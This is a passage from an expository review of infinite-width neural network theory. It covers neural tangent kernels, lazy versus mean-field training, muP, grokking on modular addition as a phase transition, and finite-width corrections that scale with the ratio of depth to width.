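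If all the eigenvalues are positive, every training error goes to zero. This answered an old question about gradient descent, which might have got stuck because the loss of a neural network is a complicated, non-convex function of its weights. In the limit, the loss is a convex function of the outputs, and the outputs move as if no such obstacle existed. If the initial output is zero, the trained network predicts

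f(x) = Σₚ Σ_q Θ(x, xₚ) (Θ⁻¹)ₚ_q y_q.

Statisticians already knew this formula as kernel regression, in which the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved that a wide enough finite-width ReLU network, with its output scaled down, comes as close to this prediction as desired. But the width their proof requires grows as a power of the number of training examples, and practical networks usually have far fewer units per layer than training examples.

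### The lazy regime

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argue in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this behaviour comes from the scaling of the output, not from width alone. If a smooth model's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a large constant lets a tiny change in the weights fit the data, so the derivatives with respect to the weights barely change during training. The model then behaves as a linear function of its weights, although it remains nonlinear in its inputs. They call this lazy training.

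For a two-layer network with a factor α(n) in front of the sum, their estimate of the departure from linear behaviour is of order

1/√n + 1/(n α(n)).

With α(n) = 1/√n, both terms vanish as n grows and the network becomes lazy. With α(n) = 1/n, the second term stays at 1, so the estimate no longer implies that the network becomes lazy. The infinite-width limit therefore depends on the parameterization.

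### The gain in simplicity

As with physical theories, Roberts measures how much simpler the network becomes by counting the quantities needed to describe its output on P inputs. If any group of inputs can have its own pattern of correlation, the description needs about 2^P quantities. A Gaussian process with mean zero needs only the covariance for each pair of inputs, on the order of P² quantities, and none of the network's infinitely many weights. For 50 inputs, the count falls from about 10¹⁵ to 1,275.

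Describing training requires only one more matrix, Θ, which also has one entry per pair of inputs. A recursion like the one for C computes it from the network's design and the inputs. The infinite network meets the standard for emergent simplicity because closed equations for a few kinds of collective quantity predict its whole training curve and its test loss.

### What frozen representations cost

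The weighted sum wᵢ · x inside each neuron changes by only about 1/√n, so training leaves the similarities K(x, x′) unchanged. Jacot and colleagues point out that the lower layers still help fit the data, because many negligible changes there can add up to a large change in the output. But the network does not develop a representation suited to its task, and Roberts thinks the limit stops being a useful model of deep learning at this point.

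The loss is easiest to see when the target depends on one hidden direction. Suppose each input has d = 100 entries and the correct output is

y = s³ − 3s, with s = u · x,

where u is a direction of length 1 that the learner does not know. A learner that found u would only have to fit a curve in one variable. But the NTK of a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. It treats all directions alike and cannot come to favour u during training. Kernel regression must in effect search among all cubic polynomials in 100 variables, which have 171,700 different cubic terms.

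*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proves a limit on every kernel of this type, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If the number of examples is well below d^(ℓ+1), the kernel can fit at most the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ or lower. The target above has essentially no part of degree 2 or lower, so with far fewer than d³ examples, which is a million here, kernel regression does hardly better than always guessing the average. The theorem gives the power of d but not the constant in front of it, so a million is only a rough threshold. Doubling d multiplies the threshold by eight. In the paper's simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, the linearised network failed to beat a constant guess on another simple cubic.

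A network that changes its representations can learn from far fewer examples. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* showed that about d² examples are enough for a large family of polynomials of degree p, where kernels need about d^p. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one hidden direction from about d examples, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the degree.

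This advantage requires a network that can move its representations and a training method that moves them in the right direction. Earlier analyses of gradient training had found that, for some of these targets, networks also needed a number of examples that was a high power of d. Lee and colleagues avoided this by reusing the same batch of examples, which extracts information that a single pass misses.

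### Kernels against ordinary networks

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem does not predict how kernels perform on them. Arora and colleagues tested kernels on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, and compared each network with the exact kernel of its infinitely wide version. Some of the networks had pooling, which averages the final features over all positions. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network and kernel classified correctly.

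| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The kernels do better at three layers, and the networks at 11 and 21. The best kernel is about six points behind the best network, a smaller gap than the theory of hidden directions might suggest. Arora and colleagues left out common aids such as data augmentation (adding shifted or mirrored copies of the images), so these networks performed well below the best of their time.

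Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran a broader comparison on the same images. In their basic setting, a fully connected network reached 46–48% accuracy and its NTK reached 58%. The order reversed for pooled convolutional networks, which reached about 80% against 77% for their kernel. Much of the kernel's lead in the fully connected case came from self-averaging, which removes the randomness that a finite network keeps from its initial weights. When Lee and colleagues averaged the outputs of 64 finite fully connected networks, accuracy rose to about 58%. The same averaging moved the pooled networks further ahead of their kernel.

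Lee and colleagues also tested the Gaussian-process kernel C, which corresponds to training only the last layer. It usually did slightly better than the NTK, which corresponds to training every layer, so training the lower layers brought no clear benefit on these tasks in the lazy regime. Suitable preprocessing of the images closed part of the remaining gap, bringing the pooled kernel to about 83%. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% with a fixed kernel by adding mirrored images and a form of local averaging. This matched AlexNet, the network that made deep learning prominent in 2012.

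Chizat and colleagues found a much larger gap by forcing ordinary designs into the lazy regime. A widened VGG-11 network scored 89.7% on CIFAR-10 with normal training and 61.7% when lazy. But the lazy network classified only 61% of its training images correctly, so it was far from fully trained. Some eigenvalues of its kernel were so small that the corresponding errors hardly decayed. The gap would therefore be smaller if the kernel's final predictions were used.

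Two methods can also differ in how quickly they improve with more data, which accuracy at a single training-set size doesn't show. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured this rate in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish synthetic images of dogs and horses, and fitted its test error to a power law, P^(−β), where P is the number of training examples. The exponent β was 0.307 for the network and 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network and 26 times as much for the kernel. The kernel of the finite network at its random initialization improved even more slowly, with an exponent of 0.185.

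Vyas and colleagues used the parameterization that leads to the NTK, so their networks had to approach the kernel once they were wide enough. At a fixed number of examples, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then reduced it as the network approached the kernel. The kernel described the network more accurately because the network was losing its advantage over the kernel. This is the best evidence that the lazy limit misses something important about useful networks, although it comes from small image tasks with two classes.

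### What the kernel is still good for

The NTK remains a standard tool for proofs. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) describes it as one of the most successful ways to analyse training and generalisation, and credits it with reviving research on kernel regression. Researchers also compute the kernel from a finite network's gradients to study models that are far from the infinite-width limit.

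Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task, is a natural case for the linear approximation. The approximation is taken around the trained weights, so the kernel contains features the model has already learned. Chizat and colleagues give a reason to expect the approximation to work better here. Their measure of how far training departs from linear behaviour is proportional to the initial error, which is small if the model already nearly solves the new task. If the task needs new features, the approximation is likely to fail. Vyas and colleagues found that kernels taken from trained networks got better as those networks were trained on more data. But a kernel taken after training on a fixed number of examples improved more slowly with further data than the network did.

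Data attribution is the task of determining which training examples are responsible for a given prediction. For most networks, the direct way is to remove an example and train again, which takes too much computation to do for every example. Kernel regression makes this much easier because its prediction is an explicit weighted sum of the training labels, so the effect of changing or removing one follows from the matrix Θ. For large models Θ is itself too big, so practical methods first compress each example's gradient into a shorter list of numbers. These local estimates describe how the prediction would respond to small changes around the trained weights, and they can miss how an example earlier in training shaped the features the kernel depends on.

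## Can a network of infinite width still learn features?

An infinitely wide network can still learn features if its output is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden neurons. Features are the properties of an input that the hidden neurons respond to, and a network learns them by changing its representations. The output factor determines how far the weights must move to fit the data. Suppose a network has 10,000 hidden neurons and its output on some input needs to rise by 1. In the lazy regime, where the factor is 1/√n, each term aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x) needs to rise by only 0.01 on average. With a factor of 1/n, each term must rise by 1 on average, whatever the width, so the representations still change in the infinite-width limit.

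The smaller factor also makes an infinitely wide network start as the function that is zero everywhere. It shrinks the derivatives of the output from 1/√n to 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n. Otherwise training would take about n times as many steps.

### Neurons as a moving cloud

With this larger learning rate and very small steps, neuron i moves according to

daᵢ/dt = −Σₚ eₚ φ(wᵢ · xₚ),

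dwᵢ/dt = −Σₚ eₚ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ · xₚ) xₚ,

where eₚ = f(xₚ) − yₚ is again the error on example p, and the unit of time absorbs the constants. The width no longer appears. The label i does not matter either, because two neurons that start with the same weights always move together. It is therefore enough to know how densely the neurons fill each region of weight space. If ρ(a, w) is that density, the output is an average over it:

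f(x) = ∫ a φ(w · x) ρ(a, w) da dw.

Let v be the velocity that the two equations of motion give to a neuron at the point (a, w). Training neither creates nor destroys neurons, so the density at a point changes only when neurons flow in or out:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇ · (ρv).

The density of a fluid obeys the same equation. Here, however, v depends on ρ, because the whole cloud of neurons determines the errors eₚ. These errors move each neuron, which changes the cloud. The Curie–Weiss magnet has the same feedback loop, but with a single number m instead of a distribution.

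Several groups found this limit in 2018, including Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks*. The equation also holds for a cloud of finitely many points, and *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) writes it in that form. A finite network's starting cloud is n random draws from the bell curve. Infinite width replaces those draws with the bell curve itself, which removes the randomness, so every infinite network with the same design and data follows the same path.

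The initial cloud of weights in a fully connected network has no preferred direction. If the target depends on one hidden direction u, training can stretch the cloud along u. In the lazy regime, the kernel is fixed, so it cannot adapt to u.

Simon and colleagues show the difference in a network small enough to plot, reproducing an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. A "student" network with 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" with three, on two-dimensional inputs. The student's output is (α/n) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), and only α differs between runs. At α = 0.1, the student's weights grow a lot and gather around the teacher's three directions. Theorists call this kind of training "rich", another name for feature learning. At α = 30, the weights hardly move, although the loss still falls. A factor of 1/√n would correspond to α = √200, or about 14.

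This experiment shows that features move, but it does not test the loop between each neuron and the cloud. Dmitry and Lauren tested this loop directly. They trained a wide two-layer network on a function of two numbers, with unlimited data, and its neurons settled into a cloud shaped like a clover leaf. Then they took 2,048 new neurons with random weights and trained each one separately against the finished network, which they held fixed. Together, these neurons formed the same clover leaf, and the network made from them had nearly the same loss as the original.

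As a control, Dmitry and Lauren repeated the procedure with the wrong background, a network closer to the lazy kind, and the new neurons no longer matched it. The experiment therefore supports self-consistency in the finished network. This is weaker evidence than a prediction from theory, because the background came from ordinary training, and two-layer networks are the easiest case.

### Only two kinds of limit

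The factors 1/√n and 1/n are two choices among many. Each layer of a deep network can have its own initial weight size and learning rate. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified every scheme in which these are powers of n. Some schemes are unstable, because the activations or the output grow without bound as the network widens. Others are trivial, because the output never changes. In the remaining schemes, training changes the activations of the last hidden layer by about n^(−r), where r depends on the scheme. Yang and Hu proved that if r = 0, the network learns features in the limit, and that if r is greater than 0, its output follows the linear equation of the lazy regime, with a fixed kernel.

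No third kind of limit exists. The theorem rules out, for example, a limit in which the representations freeze but the output follows a nonlinear equation, such as one that includes the next term in an expansion around the initial weights. The proof covers fully connected networks with a tanh or smoothed-ReLU activation, trained by stochastic gradient descent for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. Some condition on the activation is necessary, because a linear network with one hidden layer belongs to both classes when only its first layer is trained. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to optimisers that rescale each weight's gradient separately, which most large models use. For these optimisers, the frozen class is broader because its output can follow a nonlinear equation.

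Yang and Hu singled out one scheme in the feature-learning class, the maximal update parameterization (µP), in which every layer learns as much as it can without instability. With one hidden layer, µP is equivalent to the 1/n scaling above. The table compares µP with the NTK scaling and the standard scaling, which is the default in the software library PyTorch. The learning rates in the table apply directly to the weights.

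| | Standard | NTK | µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial size of input weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial size of middle weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Initial size of output weights | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate, input layer | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Learning rate, middle layers | 1/n | 1/n | 1 |
| Learning rate, output layer | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Movement of hidden activations | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |

In the middle layers, features can change a lot while individual weights change little. In µP the derivative of the output with respect to one middle weight is about 1/n, so the weight moves by about 1/n, which is tiny compared with its initial size of 1/√n. But each neuron adds up n of these changes, each multiplied by an activation. The changes line up with the activations, so the sum is of order 1. The initial weights have random signs and mostly cancel, so they can be √n times larger without dominating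 the sum. Yang and Hu point out that extending the two-layer case by shrinking the middle weights to 1/n as well would leave the network stuck at its starting function.

By this classification, the standard scaling is lazy in the limit, because any learning rate larger than about 1/n makes a very wide network unstable. Ordinary networks still learn features because their width is finite, but widening them without changing the scaling moves them towards the lazy limit. With µP, engineers can also tune the learning rates on a small model and keep them for a large one.

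Yang and Hu give a good argument that the lazy limit is the wrong one. Engineers often train a network on one task, then replace its output layer and train the new layer for another task. The new layer depends only on the hidden representations. In the lazy limit, training on the first task leaves these unchanged, so it does not help with the second. In an experiment on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word, the lazy limit placed American cities and states essentially at random, while the µP limit separated cities from states. The µP limit also did better than finite networks on word analogies, and the finite networks approached its score as they widened. By contrast, Vyas and colleagues found that widening a network in the lazy scaling eventually made it worse.

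### The order parameters of a deep network

One cloud of points in weight space is enough to describe a two-layer network. A deep network is harder to describe because it has n² weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers of width n, and its layers keep changing one another's inputs during training. In *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) found collective quantities that still obey closed equations. Their method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered systems.

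Let hᵢ(x, t) be the weighted sum inside neuron i of layer l, for input x at training time t. Let gᵢ(x, t) measure how strongly the output responds to a change in that sum. The main order parameters are two similarities for each layer:

K_l(x, t; x′, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x, t)) φ(hᵢ(x′, s)),

G_l(x, t; x′, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ(x, t) gᵢ(x′, s).

The first extends the similarity K from earlier sections to pairs of training times. The second compares the signals that travel backwards through the network when a program computes the gradient. Together they give the neural tangent kernel at each moment,

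Θ(x, x′) = Σ_l G_{l+1}(x, x′) K_l(x, x′),

where K₀ is the similarity of the inputs themselves and the last G is 1. The two-layer formula for Θ already had this form. Now, however, K and G change during training, so Θ does too.

The equations close because of what happens inside a layer. In the first hidden layer, each neuron's sum evolves as

h(x, t) = u(x) − γ₀ Σₚ ∫₀ᵗ eₚ(s) g(xₚ, s) K₀(x, xₚ) ds.

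The first term, u, is the neuron's random starting value, drawn from a Gaussian process with covariance K₀. The second is how much training has changed that value so far. Deeper layers have the same structure, with K of the layer below in place of K₀ and an extra term, because the same random weights carry signals both forwards and backwards. This extra term requires two more order parameters, which measure how the forward and backward signals affect each other. Given all the order parameters, every neuron in a layer is an independent draw from one distribution, and averages over that distribution must equal those same order parameters. Bordelon and Pehlevan find the solution numerically. They guess the kernels, sample neurons, recompute the kernels from the sample and repeat until the kernels stop changing.

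The constant γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. It is the inverse of the multiplier α in the student–teacher experiment, and at γ₀ = 0 the second term disappears and the kernels freeze. One simple case shows its effect. Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, and training inputs that are all perpendicular and equally long. If y is the overall size of the targets and E the overall size of the remaining error, then

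dE/dt = −2 √(1 + γ₀²(y − E)²) E.

In the lazy case, the error decays at a constant rate of 2. With γ₀ = 3 and y = 1, the rate rises from 2 to 6.3 as the network learns. K, the similarity between hidden representations, grows by the same factor along the direction of the targets and does not grow in any other direction. So feature learning here stretches the representation in the one useful direction, which speeds up the rest of the learning.

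The derivation uses methods from physics that are not fully rigorous, but at γ₀ = 1 its equations match those that Yang and Hu derived rigorously. Bordelon and Pehlevan also compared it with a trained tanh network that had three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons. The theory predicted the kernels and the distribution of the neurons' sums, and for other widths the agreement became nearly perfect at around 500 neurons. But the training set had only ten images. They also compared convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels on a more realistic task, telling boats from planes. The test losses followed nearly the same curves at equal γ₀. This supports the existence of a limit but does not test the equations, which would have taken too much computation to solve for so many images.

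### Modular addition as a phase transition

A mean-field theory is more convincing if it identifies what the neurons learn. The best-known attempt uses modular addition, where the network receives two numbers x and y between 0 and q − 1, for a prime q, and must output the remainder when x + y is divided by q. Small networks often show "grokking" on this task, meaning that they fit their training examples early but get new ones right only much later.

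Trained networks solve the problem with waves. In a network whose activation function is the square, a neuron can hold the weight cos(2πkx/q + α) for each possible x and cos(2πky/q + β) for each possible y, where k is a whole number, the frequency, and α and β are arbitrary shifts. Squaring the sum of the two cosines produces several terms, one of which is

cos(2πk(x + y)/q + α + β).

This is the only term that depends on x and y through their sum. The output layer combines many neurons with different shifts so that the unwanted terms cancel, leaving cos(2πk(x + y − z)/q) for each candidate answer z. This value is largest when z is correct. Other frequencies also peak at the correct answer but give different values to the wrong ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote.

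Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived these waves from a mean-field theory. They studied networks trained with added random noise until the distribution of the weights stops changing, which is equivalent to Bayesian learning. The learner begins with a prior, a bell curve over all possible weights, and multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by a factor that falls exponentially with its loss. In the mean-field limit, the resulting distribution splits into an independent one for each neuron, and the neurons affect one another only through the whole network's remaining error.

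The symmetries of modular addition then simplify the problem a great deal. Shifting x or y only shifts the answer, which makes waves the natural variables. Multiplying both by the same number permutes the frequencies, so all of them are equivalent when q is prime. The remaining error turns out to be a single number times the target. For one frequency, let A be the squared strength of the wave in a neuron's weights. The probability of A is roughly exp(−q S(A)), with

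S(A) = A − gA² + cA³.

The first term is the penalty for large weights. The second is the benefit of reducing the error, and its coefficient g is proportional to the square of the remaining error and increases as the noise falls. The third comes from an additional penalty on very large weights. Since q multiplies S just as N multiplied the bracketed expression for the magnet, only the lowest point of S matters when q is large.

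For small g, S is lowest at A = 0, so the neuron carries no wave. At g = 2√c the formula becomes S = A(1 − √c A)², which is zero at both A = 0 and A = 1/√c. For larger g, the second minimum is lower. The strength that minimises S therefore jumps from zero to 1/√c, whereas the magnetisation of the Curie–Weiss magnet grew smoothly from zero. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and boiling water is the standard example.

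Each neuron that starts to carry a wave reduces the error, which lowers g for the others, so the neurons don't all jump together. Over a range of noise levels, some neurons carry waves and others do not, much as droplets coexist with vapour. Rubin and colleagues calculated that, with 1,000 neurons and q = 401, this mixed phase begins when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. The remaining error drops by about 30% over this range, and below 0.175 nearly every neuron carries a wave.

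Dmitry and Lauren regard this as a complete statistical account of what each neuron does in a problem that researchers first understood by reverse-engineering trained networks. It gives much more than a loss curve, but it depends on some convenient choices. Rubin and colleagues picked the extra penalty so that the frequencies would separate, although a more natural penalty gave similar results. They also trained on all q² pairs of numbers, which leaves no new examples on which to observe delayed generalization. Their transition happens as the noise changes, whereas grokking usually refers to a change over time.

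The waves do not depend on these choices. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov trained a similar network, also with its output scaled by 1/n, using plain gradient descent without any penalty. The network grokked, and its weights were the cosines that the theory predicts. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) attributes the delay in grokking to a shift from lazy to rich training, and reports that smaller initial weights could remove the delay entirely.

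In a second problem, Rubin and colleagues tested their method on networks trained to learn the sum of a linear and a cubic function of one hidden direction. They trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The cubic part began to appear at a noise variance of about 0.18, more sharply in the larger systems, and the method predicted the distribution of neurons well except close to this transition. They estimated that a fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part. This target is easier to learn than the purely cubic one discussed earlier because its linear part points to the hidden direction.

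### What the infinite network can learn

Vaintrob and Hänni (2026) proved in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* that, for Bayesian learning and up to polynomial factors, infinite width neither gives the mean-field limit abilities that no practical network has nor removes abilities that narrow networks have. If the limit had such extra abilities, we could infer little about real networks from its success on a task.

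The theorem concerns targets that assign a number between −1 and 1 to each string of d bits. An amount is "polynomial" if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d, which is computer scientists' usual standard for what is feasible. For networks of any fixed depth L, three statements are equivalent:

- The infinitely wide network learns the target from polynomially many random examples.
- Some network of polynomial width learns it from polynomially many random examples.
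- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that tends to zero.

Lazy networks do not learn features; they behave like fixed kernels. This limits them on parity targets, which depend on whether the number of −1s among certain bits is odd or even. Small networks can compute parities, but fixed kernels need more than polynomially many examples to learn them.

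The proof measures the complexity of a target by how unlikely a random network is to compute it. With 1/n scaling, a wide random network outputs almost zero, and the probability that it fits the target falls with the width n as e^(−sn). The rate s is the negative log-probability per neuron, and it does not depend on the width. Vaintrob and Hänni show that s is polynomial exactly when a small network can compute the target.

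In one direction, they copy the small network into a large one. If the small network has W neurons per layer, they divide the n neurons in each wide layer into W groups, and every neuron in a group imitates the same original neuron. This fixes at most d + W + 1 numbers per neuron, a bound that does not depend on n, and leaves the rest random.

In the other direction, they build a small network by sampling polynomially many neurons from the infinite one. They keep the few directions in which the data shaped each layer and redraw everything else at random. The small network's output is close to the infinite one's on every input. Because the small network has relatively few parameters, it cannot match a large random sample by luck, so a good fit to the training data implies a good fit to new data.

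The assumptions exclude much of current practice. Inputs must be uniformly random bits, and the activation function must be bounded, which rules out ReLU. The powers in the bounds grow with depth, so the guarantees become practically useless for deep networks. Most importantly, the theorem concerns the number of examples needed, not computing time. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent, or any other practical algorithm, would find the networks that Bayesian learning favors. The result makes it reasonable to study the infinite network in place of a finite one, but it doesn't predict what a particular training run will learn.

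### Can independent neurons cooperate?

In all these theories, the neurons of a layer are independent draws from one distribution. Real computations seem to need coordination, with different neurons doing different parts of the work. A mean-field theory may therefore seem able to describe only tasks that each neuron can do alone.

But the neurons are independent only given the collective quantities. Likewise, spins in the Curie–Weiss magnet are independent given m, yet 93% of them point the same way at βJ = 1.5. In modular addition, no neuron can produce the answer by itself, because the square of its two cosines contains unwanted terms that cancel only across many neurons with different shifts. The shifts don't need to be coordinated, because enough independent draws cover them all evenly.

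Treating neurons as independent works in a wide network but would usually fail in a narrow one. Suppose a task needs ten different roles and each neuron is assigned one at random. With ten neurons, the chance that every role is filled is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%. With 1,000 neurons, each role gets about 100 of them, give or take ten, and the chance that any role is empty is negligible. The copying step in Vaintrob and Hänni's proof extends this argument to any small network, however elaborate its division of labour, by converting it into a wide one in which many neurons fill each role. Treating neurons as independent does leave out roles that belong to one particular neuron, as can happen when neurons specialise.

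### How simple is the description?

The mean-field limit is much more complicated than the lazy one. The cloud of neurons can be plotted on a page for a network with two inputs, but with 100 inputs it is a density in 101 dimensions, which is too many to tabulate. Dynamical mean-field theory avoids this by tracking how similar examples are to each other, rather than tracking weights, but then the number of variables grows with the data. For P examples and T training steps, each kernel has about P²T² entries in each layer, compared with P² for the entire frozen NTK.

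With P = 1,000 examples and T = 1,000 steps, one kernel of one layer contains 10¹² numbers. A layer with 10,000 neurons on each side has 10⁸ weights, so the kernel, which is meant to be a reduced description of the layer, is 10,000 times larger than the layer itself. The computing time grows as P³T³. Bordelon and Pehlevan estimate that solving their equations takes less computation than training the network only if the width is much larger than PT, a million here. Modern systems train on trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), as Simon and colleagues note, so the required width would be far greater than that of any existing network.

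The limit still satisfies part of the definition of emergent simplicity. The number of variables does not grow with the network, the equations contain no individual weights, and the predictions improve with width. In the solved examples, whether the variables are few depends on the task. The linear network with perpendicular inputs needed one number, E. Modular addition also needed one, the remaining error, because its symmetries make all frequencies equivalent. The linear-plus-cubic target needed two. In each case, infinite width removed the randomness of individual neurons, and the structure of the data then removed most of the remaining variables.

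Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem suggests something similar for a much larger class of targets. If a small network can compute the target, the data shape only polynomially many directions in each layer of the infinite network, and the rest can stay as random as at the start. This bounds how complicated the description needs to be, in terms that depend on the target and not on the width. The bound can still be very large, and nobody has a general method for finding those directions without training a network first.

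## What changes when width is finite or several sizes grow together?

The infinite-width theories hold the depth L and the number of training examples P fixed while the width n grows. Real networks have a finite width, and engineers who build larger ones usually increase depth and data as well. A natural first step is to treat finite width as a small disturbance of the infinite limit. Roberts and Yaida write the probability distribution of the trained network's output as a series:

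p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

Here p₀ is the result at infinite width, in the lazy scaling with its frozen kernel. The later terms are finite-size corrections.

### What the first correction adds

The corrections appear even before training. Once the activations of one layer are known, the weighted sums in the next layer are exactly Gaussian, because the random weights are. For a single input, each sum has the variance

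V = (σ²/n) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ)²,

where the hⱼ are the sums in the previous layer. At infinite width V is self-averaging. At finite width it differs between random networks by about 1/√n, and every neuron in the layer shares the same V. If V happens to be high, all of their sums tend to be large. Two neurons i and k are therefore uncorrelated, since their signs are random, but their squares are correlated:

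⟨hᵢ²hₖ²⟩ − ⟨hᵢ²⟩⟨hₖ²⟩ = variance of V ≈ constant/n.

This is a four-neuron interaction, with hᵢ and hₖ each appearing twice. Each of the four factors can belong to a different input, so Roberts counts about P⁴ quantities at this order, compared with P² at infinite width. The next order adds six-neuron interactions, with about P⁶ quantities by the same count. Each further order adds two more neurons.

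For 50 inputs, describing an infinitely wide network takes 1,275 covariances. Allowing for symmetries, the first correction adds about 813,000 numbers and the second about 346 million. A fully connected network with ten layers of width 1,000 has about ten million weights, so with the second correction the collective description is already larger than the network. Roberts points out that, oddly, removing neurons makes the theoretical description more complicated.

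To describe training at infinite width, Roberts and Yaida need only the network's output and its first derivatives with respect to the weights. At order 1/n, they also need the second and third derivatives, which allow the kernel to change. At this order, the trained network depends on details of the learning algorithm that have no effect at infinite width, and its representations adapt to the data.

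### Why depth counts against width

For a width of 1,000, a correction of order 1/n sounds negligible. But that is the contribution of one layer, and the contributions accumulate. Hanin explains this in the lectures by Bahri and colleagues with a random network that has no nonlinearity. Multiplying a signal by a random matrix whose entries have variance 1/n multiplies its squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. The factors in different layers are independent. After L layers, the logarithm of the signal's length is a sum of L independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian with

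mean −L/(2n) and variance L/(2n).

(The printed lectures have 4n in place of 2n, which does not affect the argument.) With n = 1,000 and L = 10, the logarithm has a spread of 0.07, so a typical random network changes the signal's length by about 7%. With L = 100, the spread is 0.22, and the network would need 10,000 neurons per layer to bring the change back to 7%. The small parameter is therefore L/n, not 1/n.

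The nonlinearity changes only the constant that multiplies L/n. In a suitably initialised network, the variance of V divided by the square of its mean is about 5L/n for ReLU and 2L/(3n) for tanh. At a width of 1,000, this relative variance is 0.05 for ten ReLU layers and 0.5 for 100, compared with 0.007 and 0.07 for tanh. A ReLU network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons is therefore not close to the infinite-width limit, and a first-order correction to that limit is unlikely to describe it accurately.

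Roberts and Yaida distinguish three cases by the ratio of depth L to width n. As L/n goes to zero, the infinite-width limit describes the network reasonably well, but the network does not behave as a deep one. When L/n is small but positive, adding the first correction to that limit is enough to describe the network. When L/n is much larger than 1, random networks of the same design differ so much from one another that no such description exists.

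### Tuning to criticality

All of this assumes that signals do not explode or vanish as they pass through the network. Each layer turns the variance of its inputs into a new variance, and multiplies any small change in that variance by some factor. Over many layers, a factor below 1 shrinks the change toward zero and a factor above 1 makes it grow, as with the ReLU weight variances of 1/n and 3/n earlier. A network is critical when the factor is 1 both for the size of one signal and for the difference between two similar signals.

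Criticality requires no biases and a weight variance of 2/n for ReLU or 1/n for tanh. For some activation functions, such as the sigmoid, no choice works. The tuning replaces exponential changes with slow ones. In a critical tanh network, the variance of the signal still falls roughly as 1/(2l), where l is the layer number, to about 0.005 after 100 layers. In a critical ReLU network it does not fall, so the two functions belong to different universality classes.

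Two constants per layer, the variances of the weights and biases, can control the four-neuron interaction, the six-neuron interaction and all the rest. *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories* (Banta, Cai and colleagues, 2023) explains why, using diagrams from particle physics. When an interaction among 2k neurons changes slightly in one layer, the effect on the next layer is a product of k factors, each of which is the factor that governs the covariance. If that factor is 1, so is every product. The proof covers the ReLU and tanh classes in networks before training.

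Roberts uses these results to argue that successful networks have a ratio L/n that is small but not zero. In the lazy scaling, the relative change of the neural tangent kernel in a step of gradient descent is also of order L/n, so at L/n = 0 the network can't learn representations. When L/n is large, random fluctuations are so strong that signals explode or vanish in most individual networks, even if the average over networks does neither.

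The argument is persuasive for plain fully connected networks in this scaling, but its scope is limited. Roberts and Yaida themselves find that residual connections, which let a layer pass its input on unchanged, raise the best ratio. Bahri and colleagues describe feature learning at order 1/n as "weak", because the change in the kernel is small compared with the kernel.

### An effect that the expansion misses

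The expansion also requires a small learning rate. Bahri and colleagues show what can happen otherwise in a network so simple that its training equations close at finite width. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, f = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ, and it trains on one example with input 1 and target 0. Its kernel is a single number, λ = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + wᵢ²), which starts near 2. One step of gradient descent gives

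f → f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n),

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

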